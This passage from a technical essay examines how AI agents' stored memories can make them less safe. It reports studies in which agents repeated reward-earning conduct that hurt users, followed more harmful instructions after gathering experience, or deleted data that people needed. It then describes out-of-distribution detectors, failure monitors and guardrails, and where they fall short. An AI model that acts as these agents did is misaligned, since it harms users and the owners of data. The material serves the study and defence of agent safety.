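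They also gave seven models 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received. Leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had worked before in more than 60 percent of cases, even though this went against the interests of the user or the business. None did so without the histories. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, but a simulated service agent developed a similar habit on its own. Its behaviour was steady until about round 60 of 100, then collapsed shortly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The outcome entry was misleading because a customer's rating does not show whether the refund was justified.

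*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar test on 11 models, with more mixed results. GPT-5.2's unsafe answers rose from 0 to 100 percent in customer service but stayed at 0 in finance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers with or without the histories. In sales, the other ten models were unsafe in 40 to 80 percent of cases before they had any memory, so memory accounts for only part of their later rates. The test used only 40 cases across the four areas, so a few answers can change these percentages a lot.

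The histories in those tests contained bad conduct that had earned rewards. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven models gather experience only from harmless tasks, on websites and in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful instructions. On all three sets of tests, every model carried out more of these instructions than it had before gathering the experience, by roughly 2 to 14 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the seven, so its clean result on the 40 cases does not show that stored experience has no effect on it.

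GPT-4o complied with 37 percent of harmful web instructions before it had any experience and with 51 percent afterwards. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, it complied with 38 percent, so longer prompts did not cause the increase. They attribute it to the cases themselves, which show how to complete tasks but never when to hold back. Greater competence also explains part of the change. In 18 to 39 percent of the household failures they inspected, the stored experience had mainly corrected the output format, which let the agent finish a harmful task it had previously failed to complete.

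*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes misleading entries with correct ones. Nine models answered 108 requests for advice and carried out 83 tasks with tools, each over three rounds. An average of 76 percent of responses were unsafe at the start and 80 percent at the end, with no steady trend. When simulated users praised shortcuts and criticised caution, the average rose from 72 to 88 percent.

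Memory clearly made a difference on the advice questions. In the opening round, Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe 67 percent of the time with the contaminated memory and 27 percent without it. Memory made almost no difference on the tool tasks, where Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate started at 77 percent with memory and 78 percent without, and finished at 89 percent either way. The later tool tasks were probably harder to do safely, so the increase over the rounds is poor evidence of misevolution on those tasks.

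### When errors turn into general lessons

Many agents store lessons drawn from their cases, and some discard the cases. A lesson such as "Old build directories are safe to delete" omits who owned the directories, which server they were on and what permission the agent had. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken lesson can return after it has been deleted. The lesson influences a later task, the record of that task contains the mistaken behaviour, and the agent draws the same lesson from that record. The evidence for this loop is only an association. In most of the six settings, lessons derived from a suspect lesson were more often suspect themselves, but difficult tasks could produce the same pattern.

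Their comparison of what to store is more convincing. It covered three models in three simulated environments, for household chores, shopping and school science. Agents that kept raw records of past attempts succeeded on 53.5 percent of new tasks, compared with 49.0 percent for agents that kept lessons and 49.3 percent for agents that kept both. The best design, which reached 59.9 percent, kept the raw records, wrote guidance for the current task when past results suggested this would help, and then discarded the guidance. Storing that guidance for reuse lowered success in all four settings where the researchers tried it, in the worst case from 54.7 to 26.7 percent.

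### Filtering, deleting and expiring cases

The results from Xiong and colleagues favour filtering what enters memory, provided that the filter is accurate. Accurate judgements matter even more when deleting cases. The team tried deleting cases that had led to poor results when the agent reused them. When they used the answer key to judge those results, the network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. When they used a language model instead, it fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, probably because the model's judgements led to good cases being deleted.

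Filtering for success also removes the harmful cases an agent needs to work out which features matter. The agent can keep those cases without treating them as examples to follow. The best design in Wang and colleagues' study kept failed attempts, labelled as failures, and sometimes turned them into warnings for the task at hand.

When Zhao and colleagues let agents keep records of refusing harmful tasks, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. In other words, the agents made fewer false matches but missed more true ones. Recording the reason for each refusal might reduce the number of missed matches, since the agent could check whether the reason applies, but the study did not test that.

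For cases that go out of date, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a weight that falls with time:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last retrieved the case successfully, η sets how long a case lasts, and κ sets the shape of the decline. The agent ignores any case whose weight drops below a threshold. Lam and colleagues report no experiments on this proposal. One weakness is that a case the agent uses every day never expires, even if the service has just changed. It would be better to expire a case when something it depends on changes, such as the server's owner or the tool's version. Lam and colleagues also recommend keeping a permanent log of raw events and recording where each memory came from, which would help against attackers who plant false memories.

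Telling agents to be careful with memory works unevenly. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves, which cut unsafe answers in the 40 cases from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. In the later test on 11 models, a prompt-based remedy brought GPT-5.2 down from 100 percent to 0 in sales but left it at 100 percent in customer service. Xie and colleagues had more success with a tool that let agents correct their memories, combined with web search for the advice questions. It reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe advice in the opening round from 67 to 19 percent. On the tool tasks, which had no web search, the rate fell from 75 to 54 percent.

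### Whether more memory helps

Studies disagree about whether stored experience helps agents, partly because they measure different things. *MemGuard* (2026) reports that agents using ReasoningBank, a system that stores strategies from past attempts, gradually overtook agents with no memory as tasks accumulated. An agent that also stored a verifier's signals did better still. Zhao and colleagues also used ReasoningBank and found that GPT-4o behaved less safely the more entries it retrieved. Both findings can be true, since an agent that gets better at finishing tasks may also finish more of the harmful ones.

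Other differences come from the quality of the cases and whether the world has changed. Wang and colleagues found that every way of storing experience beat the average of about 41 percent for agents without memory, though the designs differed widely from one another. In Xu and colleagues' study, where services had changed, agents that had done more earlier tasks failed more often, because each earlier task was another example of the outdated call.

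An agent's average success rate can hide the harm that its memory causes. If memory lets the maintenance agent finish ten more routine clean-ups but also leads it to delete one directory that somebody needed, its success rate goes up. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) therefore counts the tasks that memory helps an agent solve separately from the failures that memory introduces.

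## Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

All of the maintenance agent's source cases come from staging servers, so it has to notice that the unknown server is a different kind of server before it relies on those cases. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how strange each input looks and flags any whose score crosses a threshold.

People often read three things into a flag: *novelty* (the input is out-of-distribution), *error* (the model will get the input wrong) and *harm* (the action will do damage). A staging server with a new operating system is novel, but the agent may still recognise a build directory there and delete it safely. An engineer's test results in a folder called "build-old" on a familiar server are hardly novel, yet the agent may mistake them for compiler output. The agent can also correctly identify compiler output and still do harm by deleting it, if a job that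 runs on Sundays reads those files.

Novelty is also hard to define. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test images in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, 55 and finally 38 percent. Nothing marks the step at which the images leave the original distribution, so benchmark builders have to choose a cutoff.

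### The main detectors

An image classifier turns an input x into an embedding e(x), and then turns the embedding into one number per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function converts the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c | x) = exp(f_c) / Σₖ exp(fₖ)

The simplest detector takes the largest of these probabilities, the *maximum softmax probability*, and flags the input if it is low. The *energy score* uses the same logits but skips the division:

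energy score = log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

Suppose one input has logits of 5, 1 and 0, and another has 2, −2 and −3. Both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.98, because the gaps between the logits are the same. Their energy scores are about 5 and 2, so an energy-based detector treats the second input as more unfamiliar.

Other detectors work on the embedding. For the *Mahalanobis distance*, the designer averages the training embeddings of each class to get a centre μ_c, and computes a covariance matrix Σ that describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score depends on the distance to the nearest centre, measured relative to that variation:

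s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

If the features are uncorrelated, a gap of 3 in one feature adds 9 to the squared distance when that feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 1 when its standard deviation is 3.

A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from e(x) to the k-th closest stored embedding, and makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025), in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, combine this distance with the classifier's confidence and with how accurately a second network rebuilds the input from its embedding. The maintenance agent could compute the distance directly from its case base and ask a mentor when it is too large.

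A generative model offers another score, the likelihood p(x) of the input under the familiar distribution. This sounds like the right quantity, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that it is only half of it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on a ratio:

p(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x)

The model provides no information about the numerator. In one example, the familiar data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is will typically make any dog look 100 times stranger than any cat, even though both are familiar.

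A more accurate model of familiar data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. Suppose familiar values follow a normal curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a curve centred on 2. The exact model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, so likelihood doesn't distinguish a familiar extreme from a typical unfamiliar value. A wrong model centred far below 0 would give higher values lower likelihoods, and so would detect the unfamiliar ones better.

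### What a conformal p-value guarantees

None of these scores comes with a threshold. A *conformal p-value* supplies one by ranking the new input among familiar inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out the usual method. The designer first sets aside n familiar cases that played no part in building the score, and then computes the score for each. If lower scores mean stranger inputs, the p-value of a new input x is

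u(x) = (1 + number of set-aside cases with a score ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1)

With 199 set-aside cases, four of which score as low as the new input or lower, the p-value is 5/200, or 0.025. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the set-aside cases, then for any threshold t

P(u(x) ≤ t) ≤ t

An agent that flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5 percent of familiar inputs on average, because a new familiar input is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 cases. This holds even if the scores are random numbers, so the guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector will catch anything unfamiliar.

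The 5 percent false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of cases the designer might have set aside, so someone with an unlucky set may get a higher rate for as long as they use it. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of the possible sets, though these sometimes catch fewer outliers. They also show that combining many p-values can produce far too many false alarms, because the p-values all depend on the same set-aside cases. With three times as many new cases as set-aside ones, a standard test for whether a batch contains any outliers raises a false alarm about 20.5 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

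The method also needs enough independent cases. If the agent's 300 deletions came from only 12 independent clean-ups, the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or about 0.077, so the method would never flag anything at a threshold of 0.05.

### Why classifiers miss unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes often lacks the information to tell that an input belongs to none of them. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95 percent accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. To classify the familiar pictures, the network had needed only the features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs share most of those features. Another network, trained only on cars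 and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

To estimate how much of this error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on both familiar and unfamiliar embeddings, an advantage no real detector has. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and three sets of unfamiliar images. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as the minimum for every detector that uses the same features. That minimum strictly applies only to linear boundaries, and a more flexible classifier might do better, but the oracle gives a reasonable estimate of the best available performance.

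Real detectors fell well short of the oracle, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the directions in the embedding that best separated the unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But choosing those directions requires examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others. Irrelevant features can also mislead the maintenance agent, because differences in names, dates and sizes can outweigh a difference in owner.

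Scores based on logits don't distinguish doubt about the label from novelty. A photograph that shows several objects is hard to label even when it comes from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues used such scores to separate these photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. When they set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed, 66.5 percent of unfamiliar images also passed under maximum softmax probability, averaged over 14 networks and three image sets. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, at least 95 percent of sentence pairs from an unfamiliar collection based on image captions passed at the same threshold, which is no better than chance.

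The usual remedies help in places:

- *Outlier exposure* trains the model to be unsure about a sample of unfamiliar inputs. It improved detection for most sets of new classes, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10 percent.
- An extra class for "anything else" works when the examples resemble what turns up later. A network that knew keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed on hamsters and mice.
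- An ensemble measures how much several networks disagree. With enough familiar data the networks come to agree, even about inputs unlike any of that data. Li and colleagues saw detection get worse with more data when they used a related Bayesian method.

Scale helps more than these. On the image set closest to ImageNet, 83 percent of unfamiliar images passed with the smallest network and 56 percent with a very large one trained on internet-scale data. The oracle still had an error of more than 5 percent on the large network's features. Higher accuracy does not always improve detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one network. Detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined as advanced training methods pushed accuracy higher, and no detector was best across all versions.

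### Predicting errors instead of novelty

A defender of these detectors can reply that novelty was never the real target. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should reject the inputs a model gets wrong. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the right one, the model's *scope* is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor flags everything outside this set, whether or not it is novel. By this standard, some of the failures that Li and colleagues report don't count as failures. A model is more likely to mislabel a photograph of several objects, so low confidence there is useful. But the detector that missed the dogs still fails by this standard. A network that can only label images as airplanes, cats or trucks gets every dog wrong, so a detector that lets dogs through misses errors as well as novelty.

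The reply also concedes that detecting novelty is a poor substitute for detecting errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector on 27 image sets with two networks. In most tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the networks' errors, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered or deliberately misleading versions of familiar ones, and it rejected many correct answers.

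Detectors have also done poorly when researchers test how well they catch a model's errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. None of the published methods beat the simple softmax baselines across the realistic range of failures. Methods designed for OOD detection led only when the new images had little to do with the task, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also cites several recent studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did worse at detecting failures.

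An imperfect detector can still be a useful filter. Schreyer and colleagues ran an ordinary digit classifier on distorted images of handwritten digits. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of claims that are right, rose from 0.76 to 0.90 after they discarded the strangest images. But their method could not catch an upside-down 5 that looks like a 2, and they removed such images from the analysis. Those images would be the important ones for an agent, because they look familiar and lead to a wrong answer.

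So the defenders' reply works fairly well for classifiers, where someone can compare answers with correct labels. It helps the maintenance agent less, because the agent can identify a directory correctly and still do harm by deleting it.

### What is possible in theory

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider a learner that sees only familiar examples and then has to sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar examples. No rule can sort them perfectly if the same input can come from either source. Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that detection can be impossible under much stricter assumptions.

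Garov and Chaudhuri show that it can be impossible to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, even when the sources of the two never produce the same input. Any finite set of familiar examples is consistent with infinitely many pairs of sources, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in any gap between the examples. A rule that guards against all of these possibilities has to reject most familiar inputs too. They prove that if a fraction α of inputs is unfamiliar, no rule can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for every such pair. When 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 0.99 percent. An agent that called everything familiar would be wrong 1 percent of the time, so without further assumptions no rule can guarantee much improvement over that.

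Detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from familiar ones. The learner can then draw a ball of radius τ around each familiar example and flag whatever falls outside all the balls. This flags every unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, the learner can work out in advance how many examples it needs. Similar results hold when the probability of an input varies smoothly enough across the input space.

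The maintenance agent has no reason to think such a distance exists in its embedding, where two directories with different owners may be very close together. A τ small enough to separate them would make the agent flag nearly every new directory.

### Most flags are false alarms

When unfamiliar situations are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 situations, 1 percent of them unfamiliar, and its detector flags 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones and 5 percent of the familiar ones. It will flag 95 situations correctly and 495 wrongly.

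| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are right, or about 16 percent, and the detector misses 5 unfamiliar situations. If the scores in each group follow normal curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.99, so a detector with a near-perfect AUROC can still raise about five false alarms for every correct flag. For cases where unfamiliar inputs are rare, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends measures based on precision, the share of flags that are right. Precision depends heavily on how common unfamiliar situations are. If 10 percent of situations were unfamiliar, the same detector would be right in 68 percent of its flags.

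The detectors that Li and colleagues tested are much weaker than this one. At the same 5 percent false alarm rate, maximum softmax probability caught about a third of unfamiliar images. At those rates, it would raise about 528 flags, only 6 percent of them for unfamiliar situations, and miss about 66 of the 100 unfamiliar situations.

An agent can aim for a higher share of correct flags by controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard procedure controls this rate with conformal p-values. The agent has to flag more selectively, so it will tend to miss more unfamiliar situations. The rate is an average, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes, so the share of false flags in a particular batch can be higher.

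The agent should therefore respond to a flag with a quick check, such as looking up who owns the directory. Sending all 590 flags to a person would create needless questions, which make people careless. The absence of a flag is better evidence that a situation is familiar, since only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged situations are unfamiliar, but it does not show that the action is safe.

### Ordinary steps in a new order

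A detector that checks one input at a time can miss what is new about an agent's behaviour. The maintenance agent's log may contain many cases each of copying a login token, connecting to a server and deleting a directory, but none of using a token copied from one server to delete files on another.

*Trajectory Guard* (2026) tested two simple ways of checking whole sequences of steps by language-model agents. The first averaged the embeddings of all the steps and looked for unusual averages. Its F1 score stayed below 0.70 because averaging dilutes the odd step. In a sequence of 20 steps, one step that is 10 units from normal moves the average by only half a unit. The second trained a model to judge whether a sequence fits the user's task, and scored about 0.82. It still ignored the order of the steps and did badly on sequences in other formats, so *Trajectory Guard* then used a model that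 takes order into account. *TrajAD* (2026) aims to go further and identify the step at which a sequence went wrong. That would tell an agent where to resume, though this is of little use if the step deleted something.

Work on robots has gone further in separating harmless novelty from failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measure novelty with *random network distillation*, a technique from reinforcement learning that originally encouraged agents to explore new states. One network g has fixed random weights, and a second network f learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. On an unfamiliar observation the two tend to disagree, so the score is

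s(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖

The researchers add a measure of how widely the robot's possible next movements vary when the program samples many of them. The system raises an alarm only if both measures stay high over a short period. On five tasks, three simulated and two real, this rule caught 91 percent of failures and let 65 percent of successful runs finish without a false alarm. When either measure alone could raise the alarm, the system caught every failure but let only 5 percent of successful runs finish without one.

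A detector that looked only for novel observations let 24 percent of successful runs pass. A method adapted from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data, averaged 62 percent accuracy, compared with 78 percent for the combined system. But the best version of the combined system used a threshold without a conformal guarantee. With a threshold that has this guarantee, the system caught 72 percent of failures and let 84 percent of successful runs pass. The guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar, successful runs.

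Such thresholds become unreliable when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) took a detector that reads a robot model's internal states and added runs with clutter, extra objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. On a real robot running one model, the average F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But the robot failed in most runs, so predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. With a second model, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. Variation in the calibration data clearly helps, but at least the first detector is not ready for use as a safeguard.

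A robot can also move smoothly and confidently without making progress on its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a detector based on the consistency of successive actions misses such failures, and adds a vision-language model that checks the robot's progress on video. Römer and colleagues object that monitors of this kind raise the alarm only after something has visibly gone wrong. That delay may be acceptable when a robot is folding a rope, but an alarm raised after an agent has deleted a directory comes too late.

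### When the model has read about everything

A language model's training may make even an unknown server look ordinary to it. Li and colleagues describe a similar case with images. Some of their networks had first trained on a larger collection that included the source of the supposedly unfamiliar test pictures. These networks were much better at identifying the test pictures as unfamiliar than others of similar accuracy, probably because they had learned features that set those pictures apart.

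Broad training can therefore improve a detector while making "unlike the training data" the wrong test. The maintenance agent should compare a new situation with its own 300 source cases. It can use the language model's embeddings but measure distances only to those cases. Some kinds of novelty can be detected without a score. For example, if the agent keeps a list of the servers in its source cases, it can check that list to see that a server is new.

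## Comparing the new situation with past cases

Once the maintenance agent knows that a server is missing from its record, it must still decide how much weight to give its 300 deletions elsewhere. It can do this with case-based reasoning, which reuses solutions to similar past problems. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) divides the method into four steps, and safety matters in each.

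1. **Retrieve** the most similar past cases. The agent settles here which features count towards similarity. In one of Aamodt and Plaza's examples, a physician recalls an earlier patient because the important symptoms match, and hair colour plays no part.
2. **Reuse** the old solution by copying or adapting it. The agent has to judge whether the differences between the cases matter. It might adapt "delete the directory" to "move the directory to a holding folder for a month".
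3. **Revise** the solution by testing it and repairing any fault. The test can take place in the real world, in a model of it, or in front of a teacher. Nobody can repair a deletion afterwards, so the agent needs a simulated run or a mentor.
4. **Retain** the experience for later use. The agent has to judge whether it has verified the outcome. After a failure it should also store the reason, so that it does not make the same mistake again.

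### Why the nearest cases may be the wrong ones

Some early programs matched cases by surface features of their descriptions, while others used general knowledge to explain why two cases matched. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, stored a causal explanation with each patient's case and looked up past patients mainly by the heart states that had evidence for them. Aamodt and Plaza note that surface matching has the advantage where general knowledge is hard to obtain.

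Language-model agents usually retrieve cases by the distance between text embeddings, which is closer to surface matching. Developers train embedding models to place texts on similar subjects near each other. Two log entries about clearing old build directories will therefore be close together, even if one mentions in a few words that the release team still reads the files, and that detail changes whether they are safe to delete. The most useful case may also be about a different subject. An agent that once deleted a folder of photographs because the listed owner was an abandoned script could make the same mistake with a build directory, but a search for build directories would rank the photograph case far down.

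Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, built a store of 780 invented requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims. For each of 65 borderline requests, the store held 12 near-copies with a few details changed, half of which deserved approval and half denial. A keyword search returned three cases per request, and for 61 of the 65, all three were near-copies of that request. The search matched subjects well but did not separate the cases that deserved approval from those that did not. An embedding-based search would have the same problem, since the texts differ in only a few fields.

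### Comparing feature by feature

The agent can make up for this with a comparison after retrieval.

First, the agent should search for the nearest safe cases and the nearest harmful cases separately. If its case base holds 300 safe deletions and three harmful ones, a single search for the five nearest cases will often return only safe ones. The maintenance agent has no harmful deletions of its own, so it would have to take some from incident reports. One good candidate is the PocketOS deletion, in which a coding agent assumed that a storage volume was confined to staging.

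The agent then lists how the target resembles and differs from each neighbour. Any fact it cannot see counts as a difference. The agent checks whether each difference could make the deletion harmful, and to whom. A different owner could make deletion harmful because the owner may need the files, but a later date on the files probably could not.

Lawyers compare cases in much this way. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* describes CATO, a program that generates arguments about the theft of trade secrets. In CATO, a lawyer can resist a precedent by showing that the new case has a fact favouring the side that lost the old one, or that it lacks a fact that supported the old result. A difference that strengthens the case for the same result is no reason to depart from the precedent. If the earlier directory had no backup and this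 one does, the agent can ignore that difference.

### When a past case settles the new one

Legal theorists have turned this into an exact rule. They call each relevant feature a *factor*, and each factor favours one side. An *a fortiori* argument, meaning one "from the stronger", holds that if a weak case succeeded, a stronger one should succeed too. The philosopher John Horty stated the condition precisely in 2011, and Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, developed a broader model from the same ideas. For deletions, write S for the set of factors that favour safety and H for the set that favours harm. A past case c with a safe outcome settles a target t as safe if

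S(c) ⊆ S(t) and H(t) ⊆ H(c)

The rule requires the target to have every factor that favoured safety in the past case and no additional factors that favour harm. For a past case that ended in harm, S and H change places. The table applies the rule to three new directories, using two past cases.

| Factor | Favours | Case A | Case B | New X | New Y | New Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler can recreate the contents | Safety | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
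| The agent's own team owns the directory | Safety | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| No process is using the files | Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No backup exists | Harm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A scheduled job reads the files | Harm | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Several teams share the server | Harm | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Outcome of deletion** | | Safe | Harmful | *Safe* | *Harmful* | *Undecided* |

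Directory X has all three of case A's safety factors and a backup, so the rule classifies it as safe. Directory Y has both of case B's harm factors plus another, and no safety factor that case B lacked, so the rule classifies it as harmful. The rule leaves directory Z undecided. It can't classify Z as safe based on case A, because another team owns Z, or as harmful based on case B, because a compiler can recreate Z's contents and no scheduled job reads them.

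The agent shouldn't side with case A just because Z differs from it on one relevant factor and from case B on two. Horty and Bench-Capon warn against counting factors, because one can outweigh several and the total, like Mill's ratio of shared properties, depends on how the factors are listed. Prakken proves that when two precedents with opposite results both differ from the new case in relevant ways, neither set of differences contains the other, so the agent can't choose between them by showing that one has all the other's differences and more. It can use the list of differences to decide what else to find out about Z. If it learns that the ownership record is out of date and its own team now owns the directory, case A applies.

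The rule is less strict than a determination, which requires the source and target to match on every feature that fixes the answer. The rule lets them differ if the differences favour the same result. Prakken proposes a version for features that come in degrees, in which the analyst only has to specify which direction of change favours which side. The agent could then treat 90 days without use as at least as good as 30, without deciding how many days count as "old".

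An agent must decide how to treat a fact it hasn't checked. Prakken reports Horty's suggestion that the absence of some factors, but not others, should count for the other side. For deletions, the cautious convention is to treat every harm factor as present until a check rules it out, and every safety factor as absent until a check confirms it. Before any checks, the directory on the unknown server counts as at least as bad as case B, so the agent leaves it alone. Once the agent confirms that a compiler can recreate the contents, case B no longer applies, and no past case settles whether to delete the directory.

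### What the rule takes for granted

The a fortiori rule is only as reliable as its table of factors. Horty and Bench-Capon say they rely on the factors to capture every significant nuance. If the table omits a legal duty to keep certain files, the rule will label some directories safe to delete even though the agent must keep them.

The rule also relies on each factor always favouring the same conclusion. Horty and Bench-Capon discuss an example of Prakken's in which hot weather favours going jogging and wet weather counts against it, but hot and wet together favour it. They treat the combination as a third factor. Similarly, a file's age usually suggests that nobody needs it, but in an archivist's folder it may suggest the opposite. Someone has to notice such a combination before it can go into the table.

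Deletions also differ from court rulings because a ruling binds later courts even if it was unwise, while a harmless deletion may just have been lucky. Case A had no backup, so it may have been harmless only because nobody needed the files that week. The agent can guard against luck by counting all the past cases that would each settle the target on their own. If 200 independent deletions were each at least as risky as directory X on every factor, and all were harmless, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1.5 percent on the chance of harm for X. Those 200 cases are better evidence than one perfect match or 300 deletions of mixed relevance.

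Horty's second model, the *reason model*, applies precedents to more cases. It lets a court state that some of the factors on the winning side were enough to outweigh all the factors on the other. Suppose the entry for case A records that deletion was safe because a compiler could recreate the contents, and that this alone outweighed the missing backup. The agent would then have to treat deleting directory Z as safe too, since Z also has recreatable contents and has no harm factor beyond the missing backup. This result depends on whether the recorded reason is correct. A court has the authority to declare its reason sufficient, but an agent that writes "safe because recreatable" is guessing at a cause. The guess may be wrong if, for example, the deletion was harmless only because the team that owned the files had finished with them.

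### Rules for places where neighbours disagree

Few agents start with a table of factors. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to find the important differences by looking for similar cases with opposite answers. The system adds a memory to a guardrail, a model that allows or refuses an agent's actions. At the end of each day, a larger model turns users' reports of mistakes into general rules. The system also groups similar past cases by embedding distance and keeps the groups that contain both allowed and refused actions. For each of these groups, it identifies the details that tend to differ between the two sides and writes a narrow rule for each.

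One mixed group concerned telling others that a friend had attended a public lecture. Sharing this was fine if the lecture was an ordinary talk but inappropriate if it was a fringe event, so a single rule for all lectures would have been wrong in some cases. Mixed groups also confirm that cases close together in an embedding can have opposite answers.

LiSA gives the guardrail a general rule only if the 5 percent lower bound on the rule's reliability, described earlier for clean records, is at least 0.55. It computes this bound from the number of cases that supported the rule and the number that contradicted it. A rule with four supporting cases and no contradictions just misses, at 0.549, and a fifth supporting case raises the bound to 0.607. With one contradiction, a rule needs about seven supporting cases. The narrow rules skip this test, but the guardrail receives their counts.

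Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on two sets of privacy questions and one set of harmful tasks for agents, with 50 or 60 cases a day. The guardrail received corrections only for its own mistakes. The table gives its final F1 score, averaged over the three sets, when all the corrections were right and when one in five was wrong.

| Memory | Correct reports | One in five wrong |
|---|---|---|
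| None | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| General lessons | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

When the reports were correct, removing the narrow rules lowered LiSA's score the most, to 0.931, while removing the lower bound lowered it to 0.959. The bound became important when one report in five was wrong. The score then fell to 0.854 without the bound, and to 0.883 when the system instead used a rule's plain success rate, which is 100 percent after a single supporting case.

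General lessons worked better than raw cases here when the reports were correct, whereas Wang and colleagues found that agents completed more tasks with raw records than with lessons. The tasks are very different, since a privacy verdict may follow from a one-sentence norm, while a shopping task depends on details that a lesson leaves out. Lessons also lost their advantage when some reports were wrong, because one bad report can become a rule that affects many later decisions.

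LiSA's lower bound is less strict than it seems, because the system counts every mistake reported that day whose correct answer matches a new rule's as support for that rule, even if the mistake had nothing to do with it. If the system wrongly allowed six actions in a day, a new refusal rule could start with six supporting cases. The threshold of 0.55 is also far too low for irreversible actions, which Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling it a starting point that users should adjust.

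### Do models use the facts of a case or its outcome?

The procedures above assume that a model shown past cases will weigh their facts. Yao and colleagues tested this on their 65 borderline requests. For each one, they gave the model a written policy, the request and three near-copies of it as past cases. They then changed either the recorded decisions on those cases or their facts, and kept everything else the same.

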